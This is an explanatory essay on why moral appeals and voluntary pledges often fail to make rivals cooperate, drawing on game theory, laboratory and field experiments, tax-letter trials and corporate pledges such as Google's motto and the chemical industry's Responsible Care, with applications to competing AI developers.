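# Why moral appeals often fail to make rivals cooperate, and which mechanisms succeed

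## When an appeal can work and when it cannot

Rivals often share an interest that each would lose by serving alone. Fishing fleets all want the stock to last, states all want a stable climate, and companies that build a risky technology all want to avoid an accident that would ruin the whole industry. But each has to give something up to secure the shared result, and each benefits from that result even when only the others contribute. Social scientists call this a social dilemma. Every actor gains by withholding its share whatever the rest do, yet all are worse off if all withhold than if all contribute. Contributing is called cooperating, and withholding is called defecting. A free rider benefits from others' cooperation without contributing. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Economic Games*, the most famous social dilemma is the tragedy of the commons, in which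 people with free access to a shared resource overuse it until it collapses.

The easiest response is an appeal, a request to behave well that leaves the material payoffs unchanged. Sometimes the actors answer with pledges, public promises about their own conduct that usually carry no penalty if broken. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, report that the heads of several rival firms soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh also describe the obstacle: any one firm may fear that its competitors would keep going at full speed while it held back.

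Whether an appeal can work depends on what a firm would do if it knew its rival would hold back. An appeal alone may be enough for firms that would gladly hold back too, but it is nearly useless with firms that would race harder.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of a social dilemma dates from 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, persuaded two colleagues to play a small game a hundred times in a row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) credits the mathematician Albert Tucker with the story that made the game famous. In it, two prisoners sit in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent.

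The same game applies to two firms that can each pay for safeguards (cooperate) or skip them (defect). In each cell below, firm A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

One way to read these numbers is that each firm starts with 1 and can cooperate by giving up 1 so that the other firm gets 2. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Either way, A gets 1 more by defecting. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability p, A expects 2p from cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p from defecting, so the difference is 1 for every p.

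Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation here. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. The argument holds even if neither firm is malicious, suspects the other of malice, or knows the other's payoffs.

An appeal can make A confident, or even certain, that B will cooperate. But A still earns 1 more by defecting, and all A has learned from the reassurance is that defecting will earn 3.

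*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) describes an experiment on messages that included this kind of game as a side test, played by students in Barcelona. One player in each pair first wrote down their intended move, and then both chose. Senders announced cooperation 79% of the time, and kept their word in 7 of the 71 cases where they did so. Only 10% of all choices were cooperative. The rate of false announcements hardly changed over ten rounds.

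When we apply this to people, the payoffs in the table have to include everything the players care about, which may be more than money. Farrell and Rabin, two economists whose work on messages comes up below, remark in a footnote that people who play a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes often behave as if each wanted to cooperate provided the other does. Experimenters call such people conditional cooperators, and the game they are playing is not the prisoner's dilemma that the money payoffs describe.

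### The stag hunt

In that different game, two hunters each decide in the morning whether to go after a stag, which takes both of them, or after rabbits, which one can catch alone. The game theorist Robert Aumann gave it these payoffs:

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis stays out** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If Calliope hunts, Artemis does best by hunting too (a payoff of 9 against 8). If Calliope goes after rabbits instead, Artemis does best by doing the same (7 against 0). It is an equilibrium for both to hunt, and also for both to go after rabbits. This is a coordination problem, in which each actor wants to cooperate if enough others do.

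Here the best choice depends on what each hunter believes the other will do. Let p again be the chance that the other hunter turns up. Hunting stag is worth 9p and staying out is worth 8p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + p, so hunting is better when p is above 7/8. A hunter who thinks the other is 80% likely to come expects 7.2 from hunting and 7.8 from staying out, and so stays out, although both would be better off if both hunted. If that belief rises to 90%, the figures become 8.1 and 7.9, and hunting becomes the better choice with the same payoffs. An appeal or a promise that moves both hunters' beliefs above 7/8 can therefore raise each one's payoff from 7 to 9.

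Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give a rule that covers both games. Call an actor's payoff *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. Cooperating is rational when p·a + (1 − p)·b is greater than p·c + (1 − p)·d. Rearranged, the condition is

p(a − c) > (1 − p)(d − b).

The left side is what an actor gains by cooperating with a partner who cooperates, and the right side is what it loses by cooperating with one who defects, each weighted by its probability. For the hunters, a − c is 1 and d − b is 7, so the threshold for p is 7/8. For the two firms, a − c is −1, so the left side is never positive and no value of p is high enough.

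Askell and colleagues' rule implies five ways to make cooperation more likely: more trust (p), a higher reward for joint cooperation, a smaller loss for the one who cooperates alone, a smaller gain for the one who defects alone, and a worse outcome when everybody defects. An appeal works through trust, but in a prisoner's dilemma more trust doesn't make cooperation the better choice until somebody has changed the payoffs too. Askell and colleagues use "collective action problem" broadly, for any case in which each actor finds defection best given what it expects of the others. The prisoner's dilemma always fits that description, and the stag hunt fits it when the hunters distrust each other, which is one reason people often confuse the two.

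### When talk is credible

Even where beliefs matter, a promise can change them only if it is believable. Game theorists call messages that cost nothing to send and bind nobody cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such messages can be useful but don't reliably lead to a good outcome. In its first example, a job applicant, Sally, knows her own ability but the employer does not. If Sally would be miserable in a job that doesn't suit her, she tells the truth and the employer can believe her. If the harder job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, so the employer learns nothing from the claim.

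Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for promises about future conduct. A message is self-committing if the speaker has reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. When two friends are choosing a restaurant, "I'm off to Eatery 2" passes both tests, because the speaker wants company there and has no reason to say it while heading elsewhere. In a prisoner's dilemma between two firms, "I will cooperate" fails both. A firm gains by defecting even if its rival believes the promise, and a firm that plans to defect still wants its rival to believe it.

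The stag hunt falls in between. "I will hunt" is self-committing, since a hunter who expects the other to join her prefers to hunt the stag. But Aumann objected, in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), that a hunter who plans to catch rabbits also wants the other to go after the stag, because her payoff is 8 if she catches rabbits alone and 7 if they both do. She would say "I will hunt" either way, so the listener learns nothing about her plans. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) similarly proves that free messages carry no information in a model where every type of sender, including the type that never cooperates, prefers a cooperative listener. In the same model, adding even a tiny cost lets messages carry some information, provided the cost affects honest and dishonest senders differently.

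Farrell and Rabin thought Aumann's argument was strong but still suspected that talk would do a lot to help the hunters cooperate. Experimenters then tested whether it does, and their results look contradictory at first.

In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997), students in Manchester played two versions of the hunt over computers, with both players announcing their intentions beforehand. In one version, staying out paid the same whatever the other player did, so a player who meant to stay out had no motive to mislead. Pairs who agreed to hunt did so 93% of the time (137 of 148). In the other version, built like Aumann's and with the same 7/8 threshold, pairs who agreed to hunt did so 25% of the time (32 of 130). Messages still helped a little in that version, raising joint hunting from 5.5% of all rounds to 18.5%.

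Charness got a much better result with Aumann's own payoffs. His players wrote on paper, and only one in each pair sent a message. Both hunted in 86% of rounds with a message and in 17% without. Of the 89 senders who announced that they would hunt, 79 (88.8%) did. Believing a sender made sense only above 87.5%, so a few more liars would have made distrust the better policy. Charness also tried the payoffs from the Manchester game and found joint hunting in 84% of rounds, so the payoffs do not explain the gap between the two studies. He suggests that simultaneous announcements are harder to interpret, that a written promise may count for more than a keystroke, or that the students differed, but he leaves the question open.

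In one experiment, joint hunting fell from 88% to 38% when the sender had to choose a move before writing the message, and everybody knew it. Two of the six groups settled on hunting almost always, two on almost never, and two never settled. In strict theory, the order should make no difference. But listeners tend to wonder why someone who has already decided is making a promise, so an appeal is best made while the rivals' plans are still open.

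Rivals may also agree that they should cooperate but disagree about how. In the LessWrong post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, Abram Demski gives the example of two friends who want to spend the evening together but prefer different pubs. He argues that most collective action problems end up as bargaining problems of this sort, with several ways to cooperate and each party preferring a different one. General appeals to cooperate do little in these cases because the parties already agree that they should, and a specific proposal does more.

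Talk among rivals is not always welcome. Farrell and Rabin discuss a producer who offers to cut output if a competitor does the same, so that both can charge more. Antitrust law discourages such conversations even though neither producer has to mean what it says, and Farrell and Rabin think the experimental evidence generally supports the law. There would be little reason to police such talk if it never worked.

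### Telling the games apart

Informed people can disagree about the payoffs in a real rivalry, as they do over the race to build advanced AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes and disputes the case for racing, which treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is best whatever the opponent does. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous, even to the winner, that each state would rather hold back if the other did. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt.

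A third possibility is that there is no dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a laboratory race game in which, each round, two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each. Game theorists call this Deadlock. Both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so they have no shared interest in cooperating that an appeal could invoke. Risk that builds up over the race creates the dilemma. Over a whole race, two safe players expect 59 each, while two unsafe players expect 68 each multiplied by the chance that no disaster wipes out their winnings. Once the chance of disaster passes 9/68, about 13%, both would be better off safe, although the unsafe move still pays more in every round.

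The size of the risk also matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady pace, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting joint restraint is not if the firms start level. When the risk is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria. When it is high, pacing is still an equilibrium, but all-out racing no longer is. An appeal has its best chance when the risk is intermediate, because the firms could settle on either outcome and each is watching to see what the other will do.

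Persuasion can still work without promises or moral appeals. If rivals underrate a danger that would hit them too, good evidence of it changes the payoffs as they see them, and may turn what they took for a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues list correcting such mistakes among their strategies for the AI industry. Such evidence cannot help where the danger falls mainly on outsiders, since firms may understand it perfectly and still gain by ignoring it.

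### Five questions for a real case

The first question is whether an actor would do better by defecting even if it were certain that everyone else would comply, because the answer separates the two games. If it would, it needs a reason beyond trust to cooperate. If not, the next question is how sure it must be that the others will comply, which depends on how badly it would suffer if it cooperated and they did not. An actor can misrepresent its incentives, so its past conduct when rivals did hold back is better evidence than what it says.

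*How many actors are there?* More actors make cooperation harder in both games. Suppose ten hunters must all turn up to catch the stag, with the other payoffs as before. Each needs to be 7/8 sure that all nine others will come, so if they decide independently, each of the nine has to be about 98.5% reliable. Charness cites earlier experiments by Van Huyck and colleagues on a hunt of this kind, in which small fixed groups reached the best outcome and large ones did not. In a dilemma, a larger group spreads the harm from each defection more thinly. Suppose ten firms face the payoffs of the two-firm table, except that the 2 each cooperator creates is split among the nine others. A firm that defects alone still gains 1, but it costs each of the others only 0.22, which they may never trace to anyone.

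Cooperation is harder to sustain when rivals cannot quickly see what the others are doing. A firm that defects in secret gets a payoff of 3 instead of 2 for as long as the secret lasts. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when firms can hide their newest capabilities until they deploy them, a longer delay makes joint restraint harder to sustain, because a cheat can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Vague terms have a similar effect. Askell and colleagues point out that an unclear agreement may leave no clear breach for others to respond to.

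An appeal has a better chance when the same actors will meet again, because an actor who defects now has something to lose later. Demski's main point is that repeated interaction turns many apparent prisoner's dilemmas into stag hunts. Rivals who meet only once, or who expect one round to settle the whole contest, are not restrained by the risk of later losses.

An appeal reaches only the actors who are present and listening, so it can fail when others can come in from outside. Askell and colleagues observe that AI companies can generally relocate with ease, so strict rules in one country may only lead countries to compete to host them. Cooperation can still benefit its members when a few firms stay out. Among the ten firms, if six cooperate and four ignore the appeal, the six still earn 1.11 each, more than the 1 they would get if nobody cooperated. If five stay out, the remaining five earn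 0.89 each and would do better to give up. Free riders earn more than cooperators whatever the size of the group, so each member always has a reason to leave.

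## What moral appeals achieve in experiments

Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when they expect others to. A moral appeal might lead them to expect others to contribute more, or make them want to contribute more whatever others do. It would have no effect in a prisoner's dilemma if players cared only about the money. In experiments with students, households and taxpayers, appeals have usually had an effect that soon faded.

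### One message, ten more rounds

Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2014), in *Do the Right Thing*, put 320 Berkeley students into groups of eight. In each of 20 rounds, a computer paired each student with a random member of the group. Each player started the round with 10 points, worth about 83 cents, and could put any part of them into a joint account. The experimenters multiplied that account by 1.4 and split it equally, so each contributed point returned 0.7 to each player. Two players who gave everything ended the round with 14 points each, and two who gave nothing kept 10 each. If one gave everything and the other gave nothing, the giver ended with 7 and the other with 17. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which players can also cooperate partially.

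Contributions began fairly high and fell, as they usually do in such games. After round 10, each group saw one of five screens. The golden rule message told players that an action is moral if it treats others as they would like others to treat them. The utilitarian message defined a moral action as one that maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs. A third message suggested that players consider contributing, without giving a moral reason. All three ended by saying that this meant contributing 10. A fourth message explained that game theory assumes self-interested players, who would contribute 0, and the fifth screen was blank. Players knew that the computer had picked the message at random, so they had no reason to take it as a comment on their own play.

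| Message | Change in average contribution, round 10 to round 11 | Change in average contribution, first ten rounds to last ten |
|---|---|---|
| Golden rule | +3.27 | +0.01 |
| Utilitarian | +2.50 | +0.37 |
| Plain suggestion | +1.93 | −0.84 |
| Blank | +0.54 | −0.82 |
| Self-interest | −0.09 | −1.08 |

Contributions rose a little even after a blank screen, because any pause tends to restart cooperation, so the blank screen is the baseline for judging the moral messages. The moral messages raised contributions by more. The average rose from 1.11 points to 4.38 after the golden rule and from 2.47 to 4.97 after the utilitarian message. The plain suggestion worked well for one round, but over the whole second half it did no better than a blank screen. The moral wording therefore had an effect beyond the wish to please an experimenter.

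But the gains were limited. Even in round 11, the average player kept more than half of the points. Earnings rose by 13% after the golden rule and 9% after the utilitarian message. By the last rounds, groups that had seen a moral message were not contributing significantly more than the others.

Dal Bó and Dal Bó then added punishment to the game. After seeing the partner's contribution, a player could give up a quarter of a point to take one point away from the partner. In this version, 136 students saw either the golden rule or a blank screen. Before the message, contributions were higher than in the game without punishment, but they still declined. The golden rule raised them from about 3 points to about 6, and in round 20 they were still 62% above their round 10 level. After a blank screen, they ended slightly below that level. In the game without punishment, the golden rule's effect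 had not lasted.

Punishing was expensive, however. Students in this version took home $20.71 on average, compared with $23.18 in the first experiment, so overall the extra cooperation did not earn them enough to cover the punishments. These averages combine all rounds and both screens, so the golden rule groups may have done better than the blank ones.

### Changed wishes or changed expectations

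Two further experiments tested why the golden rule worked. In one, members of the same group could see different screens, and everyone knew that any other member had at most a 50% chance of having seen the same message. The jump in round 11 shrank to 1.52 points, less than half the original 3.27. Since the message was the same, part of its original effect must have come from players' confidence that their partners had read it too.

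In the other, half of the players learned that their partner had seen a blank screen. Those who had read the golden rule still raised their contributions by 2.10 points, compared with 0.26 for those who had seen a blank screen. Players who had read the rule had no reason to think it had changed their partner, so it must have changed what they themselves wanted to do.

These experiments don't show how much of the effect comes from players' expectations about their partners. Players who knew that the partner had not read the golden rule raised their contributions by more than players who thought there was an even chance that the partner had, which is the reverse of what expectations alone would produce. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including the exchange rate for points and the number of rounds still to play. They do support Dal Bó and Dal Bó's practical point that an appeal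 should reach everybody and everybody should know that it has, so sending a private letter to each of several rivals gives up part of the effect.

### Why contributions decay

Much of the decline in contributions comes from conditional cooperators, who are willing to match what others give. They soon meet someone who contributes little, and in the basic game they can object only by contributing less themselves. Their next partners then see this as free riding.

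A small model shows how fast this can go. Suppose that a share *s* of the players contribute whatever their last partner contributed, and the rest always contribute nothing. Each round's average is then about *s* times the previous one, so after *t* rounds

average(*t*) = average(0) × *s*^*t*.

If three players in four are matchers and the average starts at 6 points, it falls to 4.5, 3.4 and 2.5 in the next three rounds and is below half a point by the tenth. If 19 players in 20 are matchers, the average takes about 14 rounds to halve. Most of these players would happily have cooperated forever with others like themselves. A few free riders are enough to lower everyone's contributions, so we can infer little from the decline about how many players were selfish at the start.

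In this model, a message that only raises the average does not change *s*, so the decline starts again from a higher point. Punishment changes *s* by giving free riders a reason to contribute. It also lets disappointed cooperators object without cutting their contributions, which is the explanation Dal Bó and Dal Bó favour for the golden rule's lasting effect in their second experiment.

The size of the request can also matter. Dal Bó and Dal Bó mention an earlier experiment by Dale and Morgan that used no moral arguments. In that experiment, recommending the maximum contribution worked less well than recommending a middling one, and if anything lowered contributions. Dal Bó and Dal Bó's moral messages asked for the maximum and still had an effect, so the moral reason may make a demanding request easier to accept.

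### Promises that players make to each other

In all of these experiments the appeal came from outside the group. Talk among the players works better. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared such talk with penalties in a game about a shared resource, such as a fishery. Eight players each divided tokens between the resource and an alternative with a fixed return. As total investment in the resource rises, each player's investment lowers the others' returns. The group earns the most when it invests 36 tokens in the resource, but in equilibrium each player invests 8, for a total of 64, and the group earns only 39% of that maximum.

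*Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) gives the yields from this line of experiments as a percentage of the best possible result. Each player in the games below had 25 tokens, so the temptation to take too much was strong.

| What players could do | Yield | Yield after fees and fines | Broken agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk, no penalties | 21% | 21% | – |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% | 25% |
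| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Penalties only | 37% | 9% | – |
| Talk once, with penalties imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% | – |
| Talk, then vote to adopt penalties | 93% | 90% | 4% |

Players who could fine each other but not talk ended up worse off than players who could do neither. They fined heavy users of the resource, but they also fined people they suspected of having fined them, and the cost of the fines outweighed the gain. Groups that talked before every round reached 73% without any penalties. The best result came from groups that talked and then voted for their own penalties. That result covers only groups that chose to adopt penalties, which may have been more cooperative to begin with.

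One reason talk might help is that it lets players work out the best joint plan. Moir tested this in 1995 by telling players which plan would earn the group the most. This changed their behaviour only in the next round. According to Ostrom, such information did not reduce free riding in an earlier public goods experiment by Isaac, McCue and Plott. Moir's result resembles that of the plain suggestion in the Berkeley experiment, which had a strong effect in the first round but no lasting one.

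When the players talk for themselves, they also agree on how much each will take. In these games, they could tell from the group's total whether someone had broken the agreement, but not who. Players who met before every round could complain to the whole group, and Ostrom regards that scolding as a mild penalty. So "repeated talk" included a little enforcement, even though no one lost any money by it.

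A promise also reveals something about the person who makes it. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) tests how much this matters. Pairs of strangers in Amsterdam played a prisoner's dilemma once, so neither could retaliate in a later round. Mutual cooperation paid 8 each and mutual defection 4 each, while a lone defector got 12 and the other player got nothing. Players who chose before meeting cooperated 21% of the time. Sitting opposite the partner in silence for ten seconds before choosing hardly helped. Two minutes of conversation raised cooperation to 43%, even though the rules banned promises and any other statement that could turn out to be a lie. When players could say whatever they liked, 77% cooperated.

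Most players in the free conversations made a promise, and most of them kept it. Using the players' stated beliefs about each other, He and colleagues attribute about 74% of the 56-point gain to players working out whether their partner was the cooperative type. They attribute the remaining 26%, about 15 points, to reluctance to break a promise. Because promises were usually honest, they also helped players recognise cooperative partners, so the two effects overlap in the last step from 43% to 77%. Players whom a separate test had classed as selfish cooperated much less than the others without a meeting, but the difference shrank or disappeared once the partners met.

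Although these promises were not binding, they worked in Amsterdam because many players disliked lying and partners could judge each other in person. An outsider's appeal has neither advantage, because players can ignore it without breaking their word and it doesn't help them tell who will cooperate.

Across 45 effect sizes from social dilemma experiments, communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation (d = 1.01), a large effect. Face-to-face discussion raised it much more (1.21) than written messages did (0.46), which helps to explain why written notes did so little in Charness's prisoner's dilemma. *Reward, punishment, and cooperation*, a meta-analysis of 187 effect sizes, reports an effect of 0.51 for rewards and 0.70 for punishments. The games differ, so these figures don't prove that talking works better than punishment, but they are a good reason to take conversation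 seriously.

### Asking households to save power

Outside the laboratory, an appeal often has to work repeatedly on people who never meet, as with appeals to save electricity. On a hot afternoon, power becomes very expensive to supply, but most households pay the same price as at any other hour, so each has little reason to cut back.

*Moral Suasion and Economic Incentives* (Ito, Ida and Tanaka, 2018) describes a trial with 691 households near Kyoto in the summer of 2012 and the following winter. All received a smart meter, a home display and about $240 for taking part. One group of 154 also received a message on the afternoon before each critical day, asking them to use less electricity during three peak hours. They had learned at the start that society would need substantial savings at those times. Another 384 households instead faced a price increase from the usual 25 cents per kilowatt-hour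 to 65, 85 or 105 cents. A control group of 153 got neither the message nor the price increase.

On the first three critical days of the summer, households that received only the request used 8% less power than the control group. Over the next three days the saving fell to about 3%, and after that it was close to zero. Households facing higher prices saved between 12% and 18% in every block of three days. Over the summer, the request reduced power use by an average of 3.1%, and higher prices reduced it by 15.4%. Savings rose with the price, from 14% at 65 cents to 17% at 105 cents.

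Psychologists call a weakening response to a repeated stimulus habituation. A rest can restore the response. After about three months without messages, the first winter requests again cut electricity use by 8%, and then the effect faded much as before. The effect of the price rise lasted longer. In the three months after each season's trial ended, households that had paid the higher prices still used about 8% less power in the peak hours than the control group, while those that had received only requests were back to normal. In a follow-up survey, the households that had faced the higher prices reported using their air conditioners, heaters and other appliances more carefully.

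The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of price, because the message announcing a high price also asked households to cut their use. Ito and colleagues wrote to 40,710 customers, of whom 1,659 agreed to take part and 691 remained after screening. Their incomes, homes and power use resembled those of a random local sample, but people who volunteer for a smart meter may also be unusually ready to respond to a request. If so, 8% is somewhat high as an estimate for the general population.

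Conditional cooperation does not explain this decline very well, because nothing in the trial showed households what their neighbours were doing. The households seem to have tired of the request itself. Evidence that others are doing their part may revive cooperation among people who feel let down, but people who have stopped noticing a message need a break from it. Appeals are best kept for short emergencies, because weekly ones soon lose their effect.

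### Letters to taxpayers

Paying taxes is a social dilemma on a national scale, and tax authorities have sent experimental letters to huge numbers of people. *Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2024) combines 53 papers reporting randomised trials of such letters. In the trials that recorded compliance among taxpayers who received no letter, only 25% of them complied, largely because more than half of the estimates concern people who had already missed a deadline.

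A neutral reminder raised that share by 2.7 percentage points. Adding a moral argument raised it by another 1.4 points, about half as much as the reminder had, to about 29%. Adding a warning about audits or fines instead raised it by 3.2 points, to about 31%. The three main kinds of moral letter described the public services that taxes pay for, told readers that most people pay on time, or appealed directly to fairness or duty. No kind did clearly better than the others, and all did worse than warnings.

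Even the 1.4-point estimate may be too high. Antinyan and Asatryan found signs that researchers had reported favourable results more readily than unfavourable ones. Imprecise estimates tended to be positive, and more than 60% of the results close to the threshold for statistical significance were significant, when about half would be expected by chance. Effects were also somewhat weaker when researchers measured them more than two months after the letter. Few trials have involved repeated letters, so it is unclear whether taxpayers tire of them as the Kyoto households did.

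Most of these letters went to individuals, but a trial with Bulgarian firms comes closer to the case of competing organisations. For *How to Improve Small Firms’ Payroll Tax Compliance*, Doerrenberg, Pfrang and Schmitz (2024) worked with the national tax authority to send moral appeals to 40,000 small and medium-sized firms, audit warnings to 18,600 others and a neutral message to another 10,000. The warnings gave an audit probability of 1%, 10%, 40% or 60%, and the authority then carried out audits at those rates.

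The most effective moral letter brought in an extra $165 of payroll tax per firm each month, and a 60% audit probability brought in $353. The gains from moral letters and from the lower audit probabilities grew over four months and then shrank, while those from probabilities of 40% and 60% lasted longer. But audits cost money, while moral letters cost almost nothing. After costs, the average moral letter returned $351 and the average audit letter $298, although the best audit letter ($764) still returned more than the best moral one ($497). Moral letters are therefore a cheap way for a government to raise revenue this quarter, but a poor way to permanently change how firms pay their staff.

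*Appealing, threatening or nudging* (*Public Choice*, 2025) describes a similar trial of letters to firms that paid below the average wage for their industry and region, a possible sign of undeclared pay. Every kind of letter raised declared wages in the first four months, and the content of the letter made no distinct difference in the long run. The most effective letter combined a moral appeal with a 5% chance of an audit, which again suggests that appeals work best when backed by some enforcement.

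### From students and households to competing organisations

None of these experiments tested appeals on large rivals fighting over the same market, so applying the results to such rivals takes some judgement. The Bulgarian trial at least shows that moral appeals can influence businesses. But 92% of firms in Bulgaria have fewer than ten employees, and in many of them the person who reads the letter probably owns the business and can act on their conscience. The larger firms in the trial responded more than the smallest ones, which is mildly encouraging, though they were still small by international standards. Doerrenberg and colleagues also cite two earlier trials on firms' value-added tax in which moral appeals had very little effect.

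The stakes in experiments are also far smaller than those in a contest to lead a large market. Contributing all 10 points in the Berkeley game cost a student 3 points, or 25 cents. Ostrom's experiments suggest that cooperation weakens as temptation grows. When players had 10 tokens each and could talk before every round, they reached 99% of the best result. With 25 tokens each, and so more power to exploit the resource, they reached 73% and broke their agreements more often.

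Most of these games leave out the pressure of competition. A student whose partner keeps all 10 points loses some money but no customers. Doerrenberg and colleagues point out that a firm that pays its taxes in full has higher costs than a rival that cheats. A firm that pays for safeguards likewise has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. Managers who would like to cooperate may also have to answer to shareholders who would not.

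The effect of an appeal may also depend on who makes it. Dal Bó and Dal Bó suspect that some earlier appeals to taxpayers failed because people saw a self-interested authority trying to collect money. Rivals have reason to be just as suspicious of a company that asks them to slow down, since it gains if they do. A message sent at random by a computer avoids this problem, but real appeals always come from someone whose motives can be questioned.

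The strong results from face-to-face promises are the hardest to transfer to organisations. They depended on people judging a partner's character and on that partner's dislike of lying. When the head of an organisation makes a promise, listeners can judge only that person, and a successor or a board may feel no obligation to keep it. Even so, the heads of a few rival firms who meet regularly resemble Ostrom's eight players much more than thousands of taxpayers do. If they want to rely on words, the evidence favours a small meeting where each of them promises something specific, with another meeting soon afterwards to check who kept their promise. Much less evidence supports an open letter to the whole industry.

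## What voluntary pledges by firms and governments have achieved

The effects of real pledges are harder to judge than those of moral messages in experiments, because firms and governments choose whether to pledge, and those that do may have been different from the rest all along. In an experiment, a computer decides who gets the message, so any later difference between the groups must come from the message. Some impressive results from pledges disappear on closer examination.

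### "Don't be evil"

Google's best-known pledge, "Don't be evil", dates from around 2000. Some accounts credit the phrase to Amit Patel, an early engineer, and others to Paul Buchheit, who created Gmail. According to Popik's *“Don’t be evil” (Google motto)*, Buchheit wanted a value that "once you put it in there, would be hard to take out". He also meant it as a jab at competitors he thought were exploiting their users.

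When Google went public in 2004, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, included the phrase "Don't be evil" in a letter to investors. They argued that a company that did good things for the world would serve its shareholders better in the long run, even if it gave up some short-term gains. The journalist John Battelle (2004) took one of the letter's messages to be that anyone scared by this should not invest. The letter therefore gave managers room to turn down a profit without surprising their shareholders, but it did not oblige them to.

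Parts of the letter were more specific. In Battelle's summary, the founders called it evil to take payment for placement in search results, which he read as a criticism of Yahoo, and promised at least 1% of profits and equity to a foundation. Outsiders could check whether Google kept to either, but not whether it followed "Don't be evil" in general, because nobody had said what counted as evil. The motto also fails Farrell and Rabin's self-signaling test, since an unscrupulous company would be just as keen for its users to believe it.

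For years, Google introduced its code of conduct as one of the ways it put "Don't be evil" into practice. In 2018, news reports suggested that the company had dropped the phrase. A later version of the code still contained it, according to WHYY's *Ex-Google workers sue company, saying it betrayed ‘Don’t Be Evil’ motto*, but the current preface refers to putting "Google's values" into practice instead.

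Google's own employees tried hardest to hold it to its motto, "Don't be evil." In 2018 almost 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a drone contract with the Pentagon, and some resigned, according to Silicon UK's *Lawsuit By Former Google Staffers Cites ‘Don’t Be Evil’ Moto*. Google decided that year not to renew the contract. The motto gave the protesters a standard to appeal to, but the prospect of losing engineers may have mattered more.

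Three fired Google employees sued the company in 2021. They had protested against a software trial with US Customs and Border Protection, and they said the code of conduct required them to. ABA Journal's *Google violated its 'don't be evil' code* lists breach of contract among their claims. Their lawyer argued that "don't be evil" must mean something, because under Google's contract employees could lose their jobs for ignoring it. The three dropped the suit the following year as part of a settlement, so it never produced a ruling on whether the motto bound the company. The motto did bind the staff, at least on paper, but users and competitors had no contract that mentioned it.

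### Who signs, and what signing changes

With a single company, there is nothing to compare the pledge against. When many firms could have signed and only some did, comparing signers with non-signers can be badly misleading.

Suppose an industry has five clean firms that each emit 60 tonnes of a pollutant a year and five dirty firms that each emit 100. Better equipment then lets every firm cut its emissions by 10%. In the first case below, the clean firms sign a pledge that has no effect. In the second, the dirty firms sign a pledge that makes them cut their emissions by 20% instead of 10%.

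| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean firms sign, pledge has no effect** | | | |
| Signatories | 60 | 54 | −10% |
| Others | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| **Dirty firms sign, pledge works** | | | |
| Signatories | 100 | 80 | −20% |
| Others | 60 | 54 | −10% |

Signatories to the useless pledge can truthfully announce that they pollute 40% less than other firms and have cut their emissions since signing. Signatories to the useful pledge still emit 48% more than other firms, so a critic could call it a failure. These distortions come from selection, meaning that the signatories differed from other firms before they signed.

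Comparing the changes gives the right answer in both cases. The useless pledge added nothing to the 10% that everyone achieved, and the useful one added 10 percentage points. Economists call this method difference in differences. It assumes that without the pledge both groups would have changed at the same rate. It overstates the pledge's effect if the signatories were already improving faster, and understates it if the pledge also shamed the other firms into improving.

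### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In the United States, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most of the public did not distinguish one company from another, so every firm suffered for the conduct of the worst. According to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004), self-regulation is difficult partly because one firm's failure to control itself often harms the whole industry.

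The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a US trade group, introduced Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to adopt it. The program had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which activities firms had to carry out but not what results they had to achieve. The pollution code required ongoing reductions in waste without setting an amount, so a firm could in principle comply by saving office paper. Each firm graded its own progress once a year. The association could expel a persistent offender but never had, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust rules also limit how far competitors can go in punishing one another.

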